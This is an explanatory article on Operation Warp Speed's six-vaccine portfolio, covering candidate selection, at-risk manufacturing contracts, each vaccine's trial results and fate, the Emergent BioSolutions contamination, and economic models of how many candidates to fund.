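# Operation Warp Speed's vaccine portfolio: parallel bets and manufacturing before trial results

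## How the programme chose six vaccines and paid for doses before trial results

Operation Warp Speed was a United States government programme to speed up the development, manufacture and distribution of vaccines and treatments for Covid-19. The government announced it on 15 May 2020. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Defense ran it jointly. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccine development at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), was chief adviser, and General Gustave Perna was chief operating officer. Over the next few months the programme signed contracts for 100 million doses of each of six vaccines. For five of the six, it agreed to pay for production before anyone knew whether the vaccine protected people.

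The goal was 300 million doses, but officials moved the deadline. In June 2020, HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* (2020) gave January 2021 as the target for delivering all 300 million. By December, HHS's *Fact Sheet* on the programme gave January as the target for only the "initial doses". The original target proved far out of reach. In his testimony to a Senate committee, *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response*, Perna (2021) put deliveries by the end of 2020 at a little over 20 million doses. BioCentury, a trade publication, judged Slaoui's launch-day forecast of a few hundred million doses by that date too high by an order of magnitude. Still, two vaccines had authorization less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus, far faster than vaccines are normally developed.

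### Why vaccine makers normally wait

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the usual steps in vaccine development in its review, *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). After laboratory and animal studies, a phase 1 trial checks safety, usually in fewer than 100 healthy volunteers. A phase 2 trial, in a few dozen to a few hundred people, looks for short-term side effects and early signs that the vaccine works. The final trial, phase 3, tests whether the vaccine protects people, usually in several hundred to several thousand volunteers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then reviews the evidence and the manufacturing process and decides whether to license the vaccine.

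In a declared emergency, the FDA can also issue an emergency use authorization (EUA), which temporarily permits the use of an unlicensed product. According to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), the law requires that the FDA reasonably believe the product may be effective, and that the product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. For Covid-19 vaccines, the FDA also wanted data from at least one well-designed phase 3 trial that clearly showed the vaccine was safe and effective.

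Companies run the steps one after another partly to protect their money. Each phase costs more than the last and gives a better idea of whether the next is worth paying for. *Balancing Innovation and Equity*, a review of pandemic influenza preparedness, cites estimates of $31–68 million for the early stages of a vaccine and nearly $900 million for the whole path to a licence. Companies also have reason to wait for a successful phase 3 trial before expanding their factories, because a firm that expands earlier may end up with a plant and no product. Waiting is tolerable in ordinary times, but in a pandemic it delays the first large deliveries by however long the factory takes to start up.

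To save time, the programme overlapped the steps of vaccine development. A Department of Defense planning chart from August 2020, *Operation Warp Speed Accelerated Vaccine Process*, compared the typical 73 months from first research to distribution with a planned 14 months.

### From more than 100 candidates to six

More than 100 Covid-19 vaccines were in development when the programme began. HHS described narrowing them to 14, then to about seven. Slaoui and Matthew Hepburn, a Defense Department official on the programme, gave four selection criteria in *Developing Safe and Effective Covid Vaccines* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2020). A candidate needed robust data from animals or early human trials. It had to be able, with government help, to enter phase 3 between July and November 2020 and show whether it worked by mid-2021. Its maker had to show that it could reliably produce more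 than 100 million doses by mid-2021. The candidate also had to use one of four platforms, the general technologies that vaccines use to provoke immunity.

Slaoui and Hepburn wanted eight candidates, two on each of four platforms. Using several platforms gave the programme alternatives in case a whole platform proved unsafe, ineffective or impossible to manufacture at scale. The second candidate on each platform was a backup in case one company's version failed. Slaoui told Science in 2020 that the programme wanted six or eight vaccines because some "may or will hit the wall".

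The government ended up with large contracts for six candidates on three platforms:

- **mRNA:** Moderna, and Pfizer with its partner BioNTech. Tiny particles of fat carry genetic instructions into the body's cells, which then make the coronavirus's "spike" protein themselves. The immune system learns to recognize the spike.
- **Viral vector:** AstraZeneca with the University of Oxford, and Janssen, a part of Johnson & Johnson. The carrier here is an adenovirus, a type of virus that can cause colds, altered so that it cannot reproduce. It takes DNA instructions for the spike into the cell.
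- **Protein subunit:** Novavax, and Sanofi with GSK. The injection contains purified spike protein, plus an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response.

The missing fourth platform was a live viral vector, weakened but still able to multiply in the body. Slaoui and Hepburn wrote in August 2020 that the last two candidates would enter trials soon. The following month, Bloomberg's *Next 'warp speed' vaccine matches Merck experimental product* noted that Slaoui's description of another, unnamed vaccine matched two that the drug company Merck was developing. Merck's federal agreement from April was worth only $38 million and covered early development, and no large production contract followed. As a result, the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2020) included Merck's vaccine as a seventh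 candidate, while GAO counted six.

The six vaccines used quite different platforms. GAO classed the protein platform as proven, since hepatitis B and tetanus vaccines use it, and the mRNA and vector platforms as new to licensed vaccines, although the European Commission had approved a Janssen Ebola vaccine that used the same vector technology. The new platforms offered speed, while the protein platform had a track record. But all six vaccines targeted the spike protein, and if that had been the wrong target, all six could have failed together, whatever their platform. The failure of several candidates from one shared cause is called correlated failure.

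Adding an inactivated vaccine, made from whole killed virus, would have diversified the portfolio further, and Chinese developers already had three in large trials. Slaoui told Science that he had rejected the idea on scientific grounds. An inactivated vaccine against another respiratory virus had made the disease worse in the 1960s, and he did not want factories growing the live coronavirus in 20,000-litre tanks.

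### Making doses before the results

At-risk manufacturing means building capacity and making doses before trial results are in, with the money lost if the vaccine fails. Moderna's timeline, compiled mostly from dates HHS published, shows how production overlapped with testing.

| Date in 2020 | Trials and review | Money and production |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March | Phase 1 trial begins | |
| 16 April | Phase 1 continues | HHS offers up to $483 million for development, including work on manufacturing |
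| 26–27 July | Phase 3 trial begins, before phase 1 has finished | HHS adds $472 million for late-stage trials |
| 11 August | Phase 3 continues | Government orders 100 million doses |
| Late August | Phase 3 continues | Moderna is already manufacturing at scale |
| 11 December | FDA decision is a week away | Government orders another 100 million doses |
| 18 December | FDA issues an EUA | Deliveries begin within 24 hours |

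GAO found that all six companies still collected safety and immune-response data from a small number of people before starting large trials, as they would have in normal times. They saved time mostly by shortening the waits between stages. One company told GAO that it would ordinarily spend about six months on phase 2 data before starting phase 3, but this time it took three weeks. At least half of the companies started human trials before completing certain animal studies, relying on results from other vaccines on the same platform or running the animal studies at the same time. One company skipped the search for the lowest effective dose and accepted that it might be giving people more vaccine than they needed.

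HHS said the approach "increases the financial risk, but not the product risk". That is plainly right for manufacturing. Doses made early stay in storage until the FDA acts, and if the vaccine fails, the government loses the money it spent on them, but nobody outside the trials receives the vaccine.

Early authorization left patients with some uncertainty about long-term safety, but buying doses in advance did not add to it. The two emergency use authorizations of December 2020 drew on a median of two months' safety follow-up after the second dose, whereas an application for a full licence typically has at least six months. The FDA believed that most adverse events appear within about six weeks of vaccination, and the programme's phase 3 trials, with 30,000 or more people each, were larger than those for many licensed vaccines. Still, Slaoui conceded to Science that long-term safety evidence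 would be limited.

### Who paid if a vaccine failed

The contracts settled how the financial risk fell between the government and each company. GAO read the award documents for all six, and its figures for the first production awards are these:

| Company | Award | When the government pays | How the government can end the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | July 2020: $1.95 billion, 100 million doses | After an EUA or licence, as doses arrive | If Pfizer stops development for listed reasons, or the FDA revokes the EUA and is unlikely to restore it. Both sides expect a no-cost settlement within 30 days |
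| Moderna | August 2020: $1.2 billion, 100 million doses | At milestones, with no EUA needed | If Moderna fails to obtain an EUA, or at the government's convenience |
| Janssen | August 2020: $1 billion, 100 million doses | At milestones, with no EUA needed | If Janssen stops development for listed reasons, the FDA revokes the EUA, or Janssen leaves serious manufacturing faults uncorrected. After a halt or revocation, finished doses earn the full price and unfinished ones a share |
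| AstraZeneca | October 2020: $1.2 billion, 100 million doses | At milestones, with no EUA needed | After a long FDA hold on trials, a revoked EUA or a halt for safety or efficacy, or in the government's interest. AstraZeneca receives a share for work done, plus reasonable costs |
| Novavax | July 2020: $1.6 billion, 100 million doses | At milestones, with no EUA needed | Whenever it is in the government's interest, with negotiated payment for work done |
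| Sanofi–GSK | July 2020: $1.8 billion, 100 million doses | At milestones, with no EUA needed | Same terms as Novavax |

HHS's press announcements do not always match this table. For example, HHS announced the Sanofi award as about $2 billion. It also announced a May 2020 agreement with AstraZeneca for at least 300 million doses at up to $1.2 billion, while GAO recorded 100 million doses under the first award and the other 200 million under a separate contract.

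Pfizer and Moderna made very similar vaccines under very different deals. Pfizer took no federal money for development. Instead, the government agreed to buy doses at $19.50 each under an advance purchase agreement, a contract with one firm to buy a stated quantity of a product still in development. The government owed nothing if the vaccine failed, so Pfizer bore the risk of manufacturing early. A Department of Defense release confirms that the company started making the first 100 million doses during its trials.

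Moderna received $430 million in April 2020 for trials and other development work, according to GAO. The August production contract then paid $12.25 a dose, in instalments as the company reached milestones, plus a bonus of $3 a dose if it had an EUA by 31 January 2021. Moderna got the EUA six weeks before that date, which raised the price to $15.25. The bonus also explains why HHS announced the deal as "up to $1.5 billion" while GAO recorded $1.2 billion. Officials told GAO that the interim payments helped the company's cash flow. Economists call funding like Moderna's, which covers costs as they arise, push funding. Pfizer had pull funding, which pays only for success.

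Pfizer's price may have been higher partly because the company bore the risk of failure, though the two firms also had different costs and bargaining positions.

Because Pfizer worked independently, the government had less control over it than over the other five companies. Those five let officials into their plants to watch production and spot problems, but Pfizer did not. The five companies also agreed to license their formula and know-how so that another firm could make the vaccine for the government if they went bankrupt or made a business decision to stop producing it. The Defense Department could not get that clause from Pfizer because the department had played no part in developing Pfizer's vaccine. Even for the other five, the clause did not apply if a company only had quality problems or if the government wanted a second manufacturer to raise output.

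Sources disagree on which other companies received development money. The Congressional Research Service listed AstraZeneca and Novavax, like Pfizer, as selling only doses, while GAO reported that every company except Pfizer received some development funding. GAO's account is probably more accurate because its staff worked from the agreements themselves.

### How the contracts limited the loss

The termination clauses limited what the government could lose if a vaccine failed. If one failed halfway through production, the government could stop the work and pay roughly for what the company had done so far, without owing the rest of the contract. With Moderna, the government also shortened the maximum stop-work period, during which it could suspend the contract while deciding what to do, from the usual 90 days to 30. Moderna could not claim extra payment for work it continued during a suspension.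 The clauses did not recover money already spent, so a vaccine that failed at the very end of phase 3, with all its doses made, could still cost close to the full price.

Options gave the government the right, but not the obligation, to buy more doses at a price fixed in advance. Moderna's contract had four, each for 100 million doses at $16.50 a dose. The first orders for the six vaccines totalled 600 million doses. Janssen's vaccine took one dose and the other five took two, so these orders would have vaccinated 350 million people if all six had worked, well above the roughly 265 million adults in the country. If only the two mRNA vaccines had worked, the same orders would have covered 100 million people. The government therefore bought a modest amount of each vaccine and waited to see which were worth buying more of. It used one Moderna option in December 2020 and another in February 2021,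 and bought 200 million more doses from Pfizer over the same months under a new contract.

GAO put the awards for developing, making or buying the first 600 million doses at $12.8 billion. The six production awards in the table total $8.75 billion; GAO's figure also includes development awards. By 14 March 2021 the government had legally committed at least $20 billion to developing, making, tracking and distributing vaccines.

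If a vaccine candidate failed, its doses would be worthless, but some of the early spending went to capacity and supplies that other vaccines could use. In June 2020 HHS placed an order worth about $628 million with the contract manufacturer Emergent BioSolutions for production capacity, and it later paid another firm $160 million for capacity to fill vials. HHS intended this capacity to serve whichever vaccine succeeded, where the technology allowed. The government spent several hundred million dollars more on glass vials and syringes, which could be used with almost any vaccine.

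### Help that money could not buy

Besides early payment, factories needed supplies, space and staff, and federal agencies helped with all three. Staff at one plant told GAO that they were waiting 4 to 12 weeks for items that had taken a week before the pandemic. By December 2020, officials had placed priority ratings on 18 supply contracts for the vaccine companies under the Defense Production Act, which lets federal agencies move their orders to the front of a supplier's queue. The US Army Corps of Engineers oversaw construction, including two extra production suites at one site. The State Department sped up visas for technicians who came to install and test foreign-made equipment. The Defense Department lent 16 of its people to work in quality control at two plants that had not managed to hire enough staff.

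A priority rating puts one buyer's order ahead of others, and by March 2021 programme officials had information that the ratings were starting to crowd out makers of other life-saving medicines and of the seasonal flu vaccine. Janssen's representatives raised the same concern and added that the ratings might be encouraging firms to stockpile. According to GAO, HHS replied that the main cause of the shortages was worldwide demand, with manufacturers trying to supply more than seven billion people from existing plants.

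## What became of each of the six vaccines

Two of the six vaccines, both mRNA, supplied nearly all the Covid-19 doses Americans received. Janssen's vaccine reached the public in early 2021, but a rare side effect and a contaminated factory limited its use. Novavax's arrived in mid-2022, after most adults had already had their first shots. AstraZeneca and Sanofi never obtained US authorization, although European regulators approved both vaccines.

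In each phase 3 trial, some volunteers received the vaccine and others a placebo, and researchers counted cases of Covid-19 in both groups. Efficacy is the proportional reduction in cases. If the groups are the same size, 5 cases among the vaccinated and 100 in the placebo group mean an efficacy of 95%. The FDA wanted an efficacy of at least 50%, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) above 30%.

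| Vaccine | Phase 3 start | Volunteers | Efficacy (95% confidence interval) | US outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer–BioNTech | 27 July 2020 | 43,548 | 95.0% (90.3–97.6) | EUA 11 December 2020, licence August 2021 |
| Moderna | 27 July 2020 | 30,420 | 94.1% (89.3–96.8) | EUA 18 December 2020, licence January 2022 |
| AstraZeneca | 31 August 2020 | 32,249 | 76% (68–82) | Never authorized |
| Janssen | 21 September 2020 | 44,325 | 66.1% (55.0–74.8) | EUA 27 February 2021, restricted May 2022, revoked June 2023 |
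| Novavax | 28 December 2020 | 29,960 | 90.4% (82.9–94.6) | EUA July 2022, licence May 2025 |
| Sanofi–GSK | 27 May 2021 | More than 10,000 in the first stage | About 58% for the original version | Never authorized |

The programme gave the trials it supported similar endpoints and a shared safety board, which makes the results easier to compare. The comparison is still rough because the trials ran at different times and in different countries, with different variants circulating, and Janssen's main result included only moderate and severe cases.

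### mRNA: Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna

The two mRNA vaccines worked about equally well. Pfizer's trial found 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, and Moderna's found 11 and 185. Moderna's trial gave much clearer evidence on severe disease, because it had 30 severe cases, all in the placebo group. Pfizer's main analysis had only five, too few to support a firm conclusion.

Earlier research explains part of this success. While studying related coronaviruses, scientists had found that changing two of the spike protein's building blocks holds it in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell, which antibodies need to recognize. Both companies used that change in their designs. mRNA is also relatively quick to put into production because factories make it by a chemical process rather than growing it in living cells. The surge in infections in late 2020 also helped, because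 it gave both trials enough cases to report results by November.

The mRNA platform did not guarantee a good vaccine. CureVac, a German company outside the programme, also tested an mRNA vaccine against the spike protein, and its efficacy was only 47%. CureVac used a much smaller dose (12 micrograms, against 30 for Pfizer and 100 for Moderna) and a different chemical form of mRNA, and it ran its trial later, when newer variants were circulating. It is unclear how much each of these differences mattered. The result supports the programme's decision to back two companies on each platform.

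Pfizer took no US development money, but the German research ministry awarded Pfizer's partner BioNTech up to €375 million in September 2020 to develop the vaccine and expand production.

GAO reported that in the four weeks to 27 March 2021, the government distributed an average of 11.0 million Pfizer doses, 8.9 million Moderna doses and 1.2 million Janssen doses a week. By October 2021, the government had ordered 600 million doses from Pfizer and 500 million from Moderna for domestic use.

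The government has since reduced its support for mRNA vaccines. In August 2025 HHS began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop new ones. The projects belonged to the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the HHS agency that funds medical products for emergencies. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections such as Covid-19 and flu, a view that many vaccine scientists rejected. Later that month the FDA ended the emergency authorizations for the existing Covid-19 vaccines but left Pfizer's and Moderna's licensed for people aged 65 and over and for younger people at higher risk.

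### Viral vector: Janssen and AstraZeneca

Janssen's single-dose vaccine could be stored for months in an ordinary refrigerator. It was 66% effective overall and 85% effective against severe disease, well above the FDA's threshold.

On 13 April 2021, six weeks after Johnson & Johnson's vaccine was authorized, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing its use. They had received six reports of a rare and severe type of blood clot among the roughly 6.8 million people vaccinated with it. The phase 3 trial had vaccinated only about 22,000 people, too few to measure a risk that small. Vaccination resumed ten days later with a warning. By March 2022 the agencies had confirmed 60 cases, nine of them fatal.

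In December 2021 the CDC advised people to choose an mRNA vaccine over Janssen's. In May 2022 the FDA restricted Janssen's to adults who could not or would not take another vaccine. The FDA revoked the authorization in June 2023 at Janssen's request, after the last US doses had expired. Americans had received about 19 million doses, far fewer than the government had acquired. GAO reported that by September 2021 the government had 673 million doses of the three authorized vaccines, enough for 373 million people. Janssen's vaccine required one dose and the other two required two, so these figures imply that about 73 million of the doses were Janssen's.

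AstraZeneca's vaccine also cleared the FDA's threshold, with 76% efficacy and no severe cases among the vaccinated. Britain and the European Union authorized it, but the United States never did. The FDA held up the US trial for more than six weeks in September and October 2020 while it investigated a serious illness in a British volunteer. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced 79% efficacy, and the trial's safety board objected publicly that the company might have used outdated data. AstraZeneca corrected the figure to 76% three days later. By then the country had three authorized vaccines and expected enough doses for every adult within about two months. In April, European regulators also linked AstraZeneca's vaccine to the same kind of clotting. The company never applied for an EUA, and in November 2022 it said it would stop pursuing US approval.

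The United States ordered 300 million doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine but used none outside trials. In March 2021 it agreed to lend about 4 million doses to Mexico and Canada, and in April it promised to share up to 60 million more with other countries. Most of the vaccine made in the US was never distributed because of problems at a plant in Baltimore.

### The contamination at Emergent BioSolutions

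Emergent BioSolutions made the active ingredient, or drug substance, for both viral-vector vaccines at its Bayview plant. In March 2021 GAO listed Emergent as AstraZeneca's only drug-substance manufacturer for the US market. Janssen had also signed up Merck, but Merck's plant was not yet running.

The fullest account is *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a report by Democratic staff of the U.S. House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. It openly criticizes the Trump administration, but its dose figures come largely from the vaccine companies.

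On 1 April 2020, BARDA found "substantial evidence" that Emergent's Bayview plant was breaking manufacturing rules. An FDA inspection that month found poorly trained staff and inadequate separation between work areas. HHS still awarded Emergent the $628 million contract in May, and the administration recommended the company to both vaccine makers. Robert Kadlec, then the HHS official responsible for emergency preparedness, later told the subcommittee that nobody had informed him of these findings before the award.

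In June 2020 the FDA told Emergent that it did not consider the plant ready for commercial production. Emergent's head of manufacturing wrote to a colleague that "room to improve is a huge understatement". Production of AstraZeneca's vaccine began that summer. FDA staff made their first visit connected with Janssen's authorization in late September, after production had started.

Microbes ruined seven AstraZeneca batches at Emergent's factory in October and November 2020. A team from AstraZeneca partly blamed poor cleaning. In December, more microbial contamination and an equipment failure led to the loss of roughly 30 million Janssen doses. The best-known failure came in February 2021, when material from AstraZeneca's vaccine got into a batch of Janssen's. Janssen's testing flagged the batch on 5 March, and Emergent informed HHS three weeks later. KFF Health News' *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine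 Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds* put the contaminated material at 15 million doses.

About an hour before FDA inspectors toured Emergent's plant in February 2021, employees removed tags that marked two containers of Janssen's vaccine as having a possible quality problem. They put the tags back that evening. A consultant working for Emergent concluded that they had wanted to avoid drawing the inspectors' attention. An Emergent spokesman replied that the company had been "forthcoming with the FDA".

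The government permanently ended AstraZeneca production at Bayview on 11 April 2021 and paused Janssen production five days later. In June the FDA cleared two batches of Janssen's vaccine but found several others unsuitable, according to the American Hospital Association's *FDA authorizes drug substance batches for use in J&J vaccine* (2021). Production for Janssen resumed in August. Over the next six months the plant made 15 more batches, and all failed. The subcommittee reported the last of these losses in *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022).

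| Drug substance made at Bayview, in millions of doses | AstraZeneca | Janssen |
|---|---|---|
| Lost to quality failures before the April 2021 halt | 45.6 | 195 |
| Expired in quarantine | 60 | 0 |
| Made after the August 2021 restart and rejected | 0 | 225 |
| **Total lost** | **about 106** | **420** |
| Released by the FDA | about 15 | about 165 |

The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis put the total loss at 525.2 million doses. That is about three-quarters of what the plant made for the two vaccines, assuming it released all the other doses. Before the investigation, Emergent and US officials had disclosed a loss of 85 million doses, according to Fierce Pharma's *Emergent destroyed up to 400M COVID-19 vaccines, far more than previously known*. These figures count bulk ingredient by the number of doses it could have filled, not finished vials.

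HHS ended its contract with Emergent in November 2021, having paid $330 million and avoided paying another $320 million. It did not ask for its money back, partly because some of the vaccine had proved usable. Johnson & Johnson ended its own agreement with Emergent in 2022.

The failure could have hurt the US vaccination campaign more than it did. In April 2021 GAO reported that officials expected enough mRNA vaccine for 200 million people by the end of May, short of the 265 million adults in the country. Janssen was expected to close the gap with 87 million doses. But demand for shots fell during the spring, and there was enough mRNA vaccine for the adults who wanted it. The lost doses probably mattered more abroad, where many countries were still short of vaccine.

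### Protein subunit: Novavax and Sanofi–GSK

Despite their platform's track record, both protein vaccines came too late for the main US campaign.

Novavax's vaccine was 90% effective in its trial in the United States and Mexico, close to the mRNA vaccines, but manufacturing problems delayed it. Novavax postponed the trial in autumn 2020 because it was struggling to scale up production, and the trial started five months after Pfizer's and Moderna's. In February 2021 the company told GAO that it had still not finished scaling up and validating its manufacturing process. Novavax had strong results by June 2021 but did not apply for an EUA until January 2022, after working for more months to show that its factories could make the vaccine consistently.

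The FDA authorized Novavax's vaccine in July 2022. The government took an initial 3.2 million doses, compared with the 100 million it had ordered two years earlier. In May 2025 the FDA licensed it for people aged 65 and over and for those aged 12 to 64 with a condition that puts them at higher risk.

In December 2020, Sanofi and GSK announced that their vaccine had produced a weak immune response in older adults, probably because the doses contained too little of the spike protein. They reformulated it and began a new phase 2 trial in February 2021, which also delayed large-scale manufacturing. Phase 3 began in late May, ten months after the mRNA vaccines' phase 3 trials began.

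By then new variants were spreading, and the companies tested a second version of the vaccine that added the spike protein of the Beta variant, first identified in South Africa. The European Union approved a Beta-only version as a booster for adults in November 2022. The United States never authorized the vaccine, and Sanofi withdrew it from the European market in 2024.

### Doses delivered against the targets

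By 31 January 2021, Pfizer and Moderna had released 63.7 million doses to the government, according to GAO. That was 32% of the 200 million they had contracted to supply by the end of March, and 21% of the 300 million originally due in January.

Output then rose quickly, from an average of 8 million doses a week until mid-February to 24 million a week from late February to late March, according to GAO figures. By 29 March the total was 226 million. This includes some Janssen doses, but probably few, since the government had distributed only about 5 million of them by 27 March. Pfizer and Moderna therefore probably met their 200 million target roughly on time. At the March rate, total supply would have passed 300 million around 20 April, about three months after the original deadline.

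Three of the manufacturing bets had not produced a US-authorized vaccine by October 2021, when the government still had 500 million doses on order from AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi. It may not have paid for all of them, because the contracts let it stop work early.

### Which failures were correlated

The largest risk the six vaccines shared was that they all targeted the spike protein. They were also all based on the same early sequence of the virus, and all but AstraZeneca's used the same two changes to hold the protein in shape. Targeting the spike worked, but variants later made all of the vaccines less effective to some degree. Vaccinated people's antibodies were often five to eight times less potent against Beta than against the original virus. In a small South African trial, AstraZeneca's vaccine had an efficacy of only 10% against Beta, although the confidence interval ran from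 below zero to 55%. Novavax's vaccine had an efficacy of about 50% in a similar trial. Protection against severe disease generally declined less.

The clotting problem affected both viral-vector vaccines, even though one used a human adenovirus and the other a chimpanzee adenovirus. It did not affect the mRNA or protein vaccines. This is the clearest case in which spreading the money across platforms protected the programme, because a second viral-vector vaccine carried the same risk as the first and was a poor backup for it.

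The shared failure at Emergent was of a different kind, because nothing in the biology required both vaccines to depend on one plant. But similar vaccines can use similar equipment, which makes it tempting to make them in the same factory. Fujifilm Diosynth also worked on both protein vaccines, and Catalent filled vials for both Moderna and Janssen, so a serious failure at Catalent could have disrupted two platforms at once.

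It is harder to say whether the delays to the protein vaccines were correlated. Novavax struggled to scale up and Sanofi got its dose wrong, which look like separate problems. But both companies had to produce and measure a complicated protein grown in insect cells, whereas with mRNA and vector vaccines the recipient's own cells make the protein. The protein platform may therefore have been slower under time pressure.

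AstraZeneca's dispute over its trial data, by contrast, was a problem for one company alone.

The two vaccines on each platform had similar outcomes. Both mRNA vaccines succeeded, both vector vaccines ran into the same two problems, and both protein vaccines were late. Six outcomes are too few to estimate how strongly results within a platform were linked, but the choice of platforms clearly mattered. A funder that picked two of the six at random would have had a 40% chance of missing both mRNA vaccines, while one that backed a single candidate on each of the three platforms would have been certain to get an mRNA vaccine.

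## The economics of backing many vaccines and paying early

The economic argument for paying early is that a vaccine is worth more to society than its maker can earn from it. Susan Athey, Michael Kremer, Christopher Snyder and Alex Tabarrok made this argument in the New York Times in May 2020, days before the government announced the programme, and urged the United States to spend $70 billion on 15 to 20 candidates. Later papers by the same economists and their co-authors estimate what such spending would have achieved, so the group is partly judging its own advice.

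### What a vaccine is worth and what it earns

Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (2021), estimated the value of the capacity to make 3 billion vaccine courses a year, a course being the doses needed to vaccinate one person. They assumed the pandemic cost the world $1 trillion a month, doubling the International Monetary Fund's estimate of lost output to account for harm to health and education. On that assumption, the capacity was worth $17.4 trillion, or about $5,800 per course, while manufacturers were charging $6 to $40 per course.

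The $5,800 is an average that includes the first courses, which do the most good because they go to the people at greatest risk. Another billion courses of yearly capacity would have been worth $989 per course if it had come into use in April 2021, and $576 if in July. These figures are more useful than the average for deciding whether to build more capacity, and even the lower one is 14 times the highest price per course.

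Social and political pressure keeps vaccine prices low in a pandemic, but higher prices alone would not have led firms to build large factories early. In *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics*, Athey, Castillo and colleagues (2022) give the example of a firm with a contract to vaccinate a billion people at $40 each. The firm earns $40 billion whether it takes a month or a year, but finishing in a month requires twelve times the capacity, so it does better by building a small factory and delivering slowly. For the same reason, it gains little by building before the trial results are in.

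### The chance that at least one vaccine works

Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, built a model to work out how many candidates a government should back. A candidate succeeds only if nothing goes wrong at any of four levels. The authors drew the probabilities from historical data and conversations with experts, and these are their values for August 2020:

- **Any vaccine at all:** 0.9 that a vaccine against this virus is feasible.
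- **Platform:** 0.8 for viral vector, protein subunit and inactivated vaccines, and 0.6 for mRNA, which no licensed vaccine had used.
- **Sub-type:** 0.8 for each variety within a platform, such as adenoviruses among the viral vectors.
- **Candidate:** 0.5 for a vaccine in phase 3, falling to 0.14 for one not yet tested in people.

Multiplying the four probabilities gives a viral-vector vaccine in phase 3 a 28.8% chance of success (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5) and an mRNA vaccine 21.6%. Success here means that the vaccine gets a good trial result and its maker quickly reaches large-scale production.

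Because candidates share the upper levels, their failures are correlated. A simplified version of the programme's portfolio shows how much this matters. The example uses the paper's probabilities but is not from the paper. Suppose six candidates are in phase 3, two on each of three platforms, and each pair shares a sub-type.

If the platform and sub-type both work, the chance that at least one of a pair succeeds is 0.75. Allowing for failure at those two levels, the chance is 0.48 for the viral-vector pair (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75), 0.48 for the protein pair and 0.36 for the mRNA pair. All three pairs fail with probability 0.52 × 0.52 × 0.64, or about 0.17, so the chance of at least one success is about 0.83. Multiplying by the 0.9 chance that a vaccine is feasible at all gives an overall chance of about 74%.

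| Six candidates in phase 3 | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Two on each of three platforms | 74% |
| The same six, if failures were independent | 84% |
| All six viral-vector vaccines of one sub-type | 57% |

Spreading the six vaccines across platforms therefore adds 17 percentage points to the chance of success, even though the two mRNA vaccines have worse odds than the viral-vector vaccines they replace. That chance cannot exceed 90%, because the model includes a 10% risk that no vaccine works.

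*Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, a later review by D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, illustrates the same point with real candidates. The four with the best individual odds in August 2020 were three inactivated vaccines and one viral-vector vaccine, which together had a 63.1% chance of at least one success. Replacing one of the inactivated vaccines with an mRNA vaccine raised that chance to 65.8%. The model ranked an inactivated vaccine first, although Slaoui had ruled out that platform.

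Backing candidates one after another would be cheaper, since a funder can stop at the first success and learn from earlier failures. But D'Souza and colleagues point out that if each candidate takes a year, the fourth is not ready until the end of the fourth year, while funding all four in parallel takes one year. They conclude that parallel funding suits urgent problems, and that when delay matters less, a funder should usually start with the most promising approach.

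### How many candidates to back

Ahuja and colleagues calculated that the United States should have backed 27 candidates, with capacity for 462 million courses a month. They expected only 98 million of those monthly courses to come from successful vaccines. They put the cost at about $55 billion and the expected benefit at about $300 billion. Operation Warp Speed is usually estimated to have spent $18 billion on six candidates, although D'Souza and colleagues cite officials who put the total as high as $30 billion.

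The first few candidates add the most to the chance of success. In the model, one candidate gives a 29% chance of at least one success, five give 71%, ten give 82% and twenty give 87%. Because of these diminishing returns, Ahuja and colleagues found that half the ideal budget would buy "about three quarters" of the benefits. The share is slightly higher in their detailed results, at 80% for the world and 84% for the United States.

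The recommended number of vaccines to back also depends heavily on the cost of capacity, which nobody knew in advance. If factories, equipment and ingredients are scarce, extra money mostly pushes up prices. Ahuja and colleagues thought the capacity to make one course a year could cost as much as $40 if supply responded weakly to demand, compared with $10 in their main estimate.

| Price of capacity for one course a year | US candidates | Total cost | Expected benefit |
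|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 30 | $38 billion | $327 billion |
| $10 | 27 | $55 billion | $302 billion |
| $20 | 18 | $73 billion | $275 billion |
| $40 | 12 | $90 billion | $235 billion |

Even at the highest price, the best portfolio has twice as many candidates as the programme backed, and its expected benefit is more than double its cost.

The case for long shots is weaker if each one gets a full-sized factory. Athey and colleagues compared portfolios of five and fifteen candidates in which every firm builds enough capacity to vaccinate 250 million Americans in three months. The ten extra candidates add $124 billion to the cost and 15 percentage points to the chance of success, so they are worth adding only if success is worth at least $825 billion. They justify the extra candidates with an estimate of the gain to the whole world, although the factories are sized for the United States. Ahuja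 and colleagues estimated that the US would gain $557 billion from the recommended capacity, which is too little to justify the extra candidates. Some higher estimates of the harm would justify them, such as one by David Cutler and Lawrence Summers that implies US losses of around $800 billion a month.

The portfolio of 27 avoids this problem because most of its bets are small, so its total capacity is only slightly more than that of five full-sized candidates.

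### What early manufacturing gained

Ahuja and colleagues also compared actual U.S. policy with two alternatives, one in which no company built capacity before authorization and one in which the government followed their advice.

| Early investment | 70% of Americans vaccinated by | US benefit compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| None | October 2021 | – |
| Actual | July 2021 | $390 billion |
| Recommended | March 2021 | $557 billion |

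For the world, the corresponding benefits were $1.6 trillion and $2.7 trillion.

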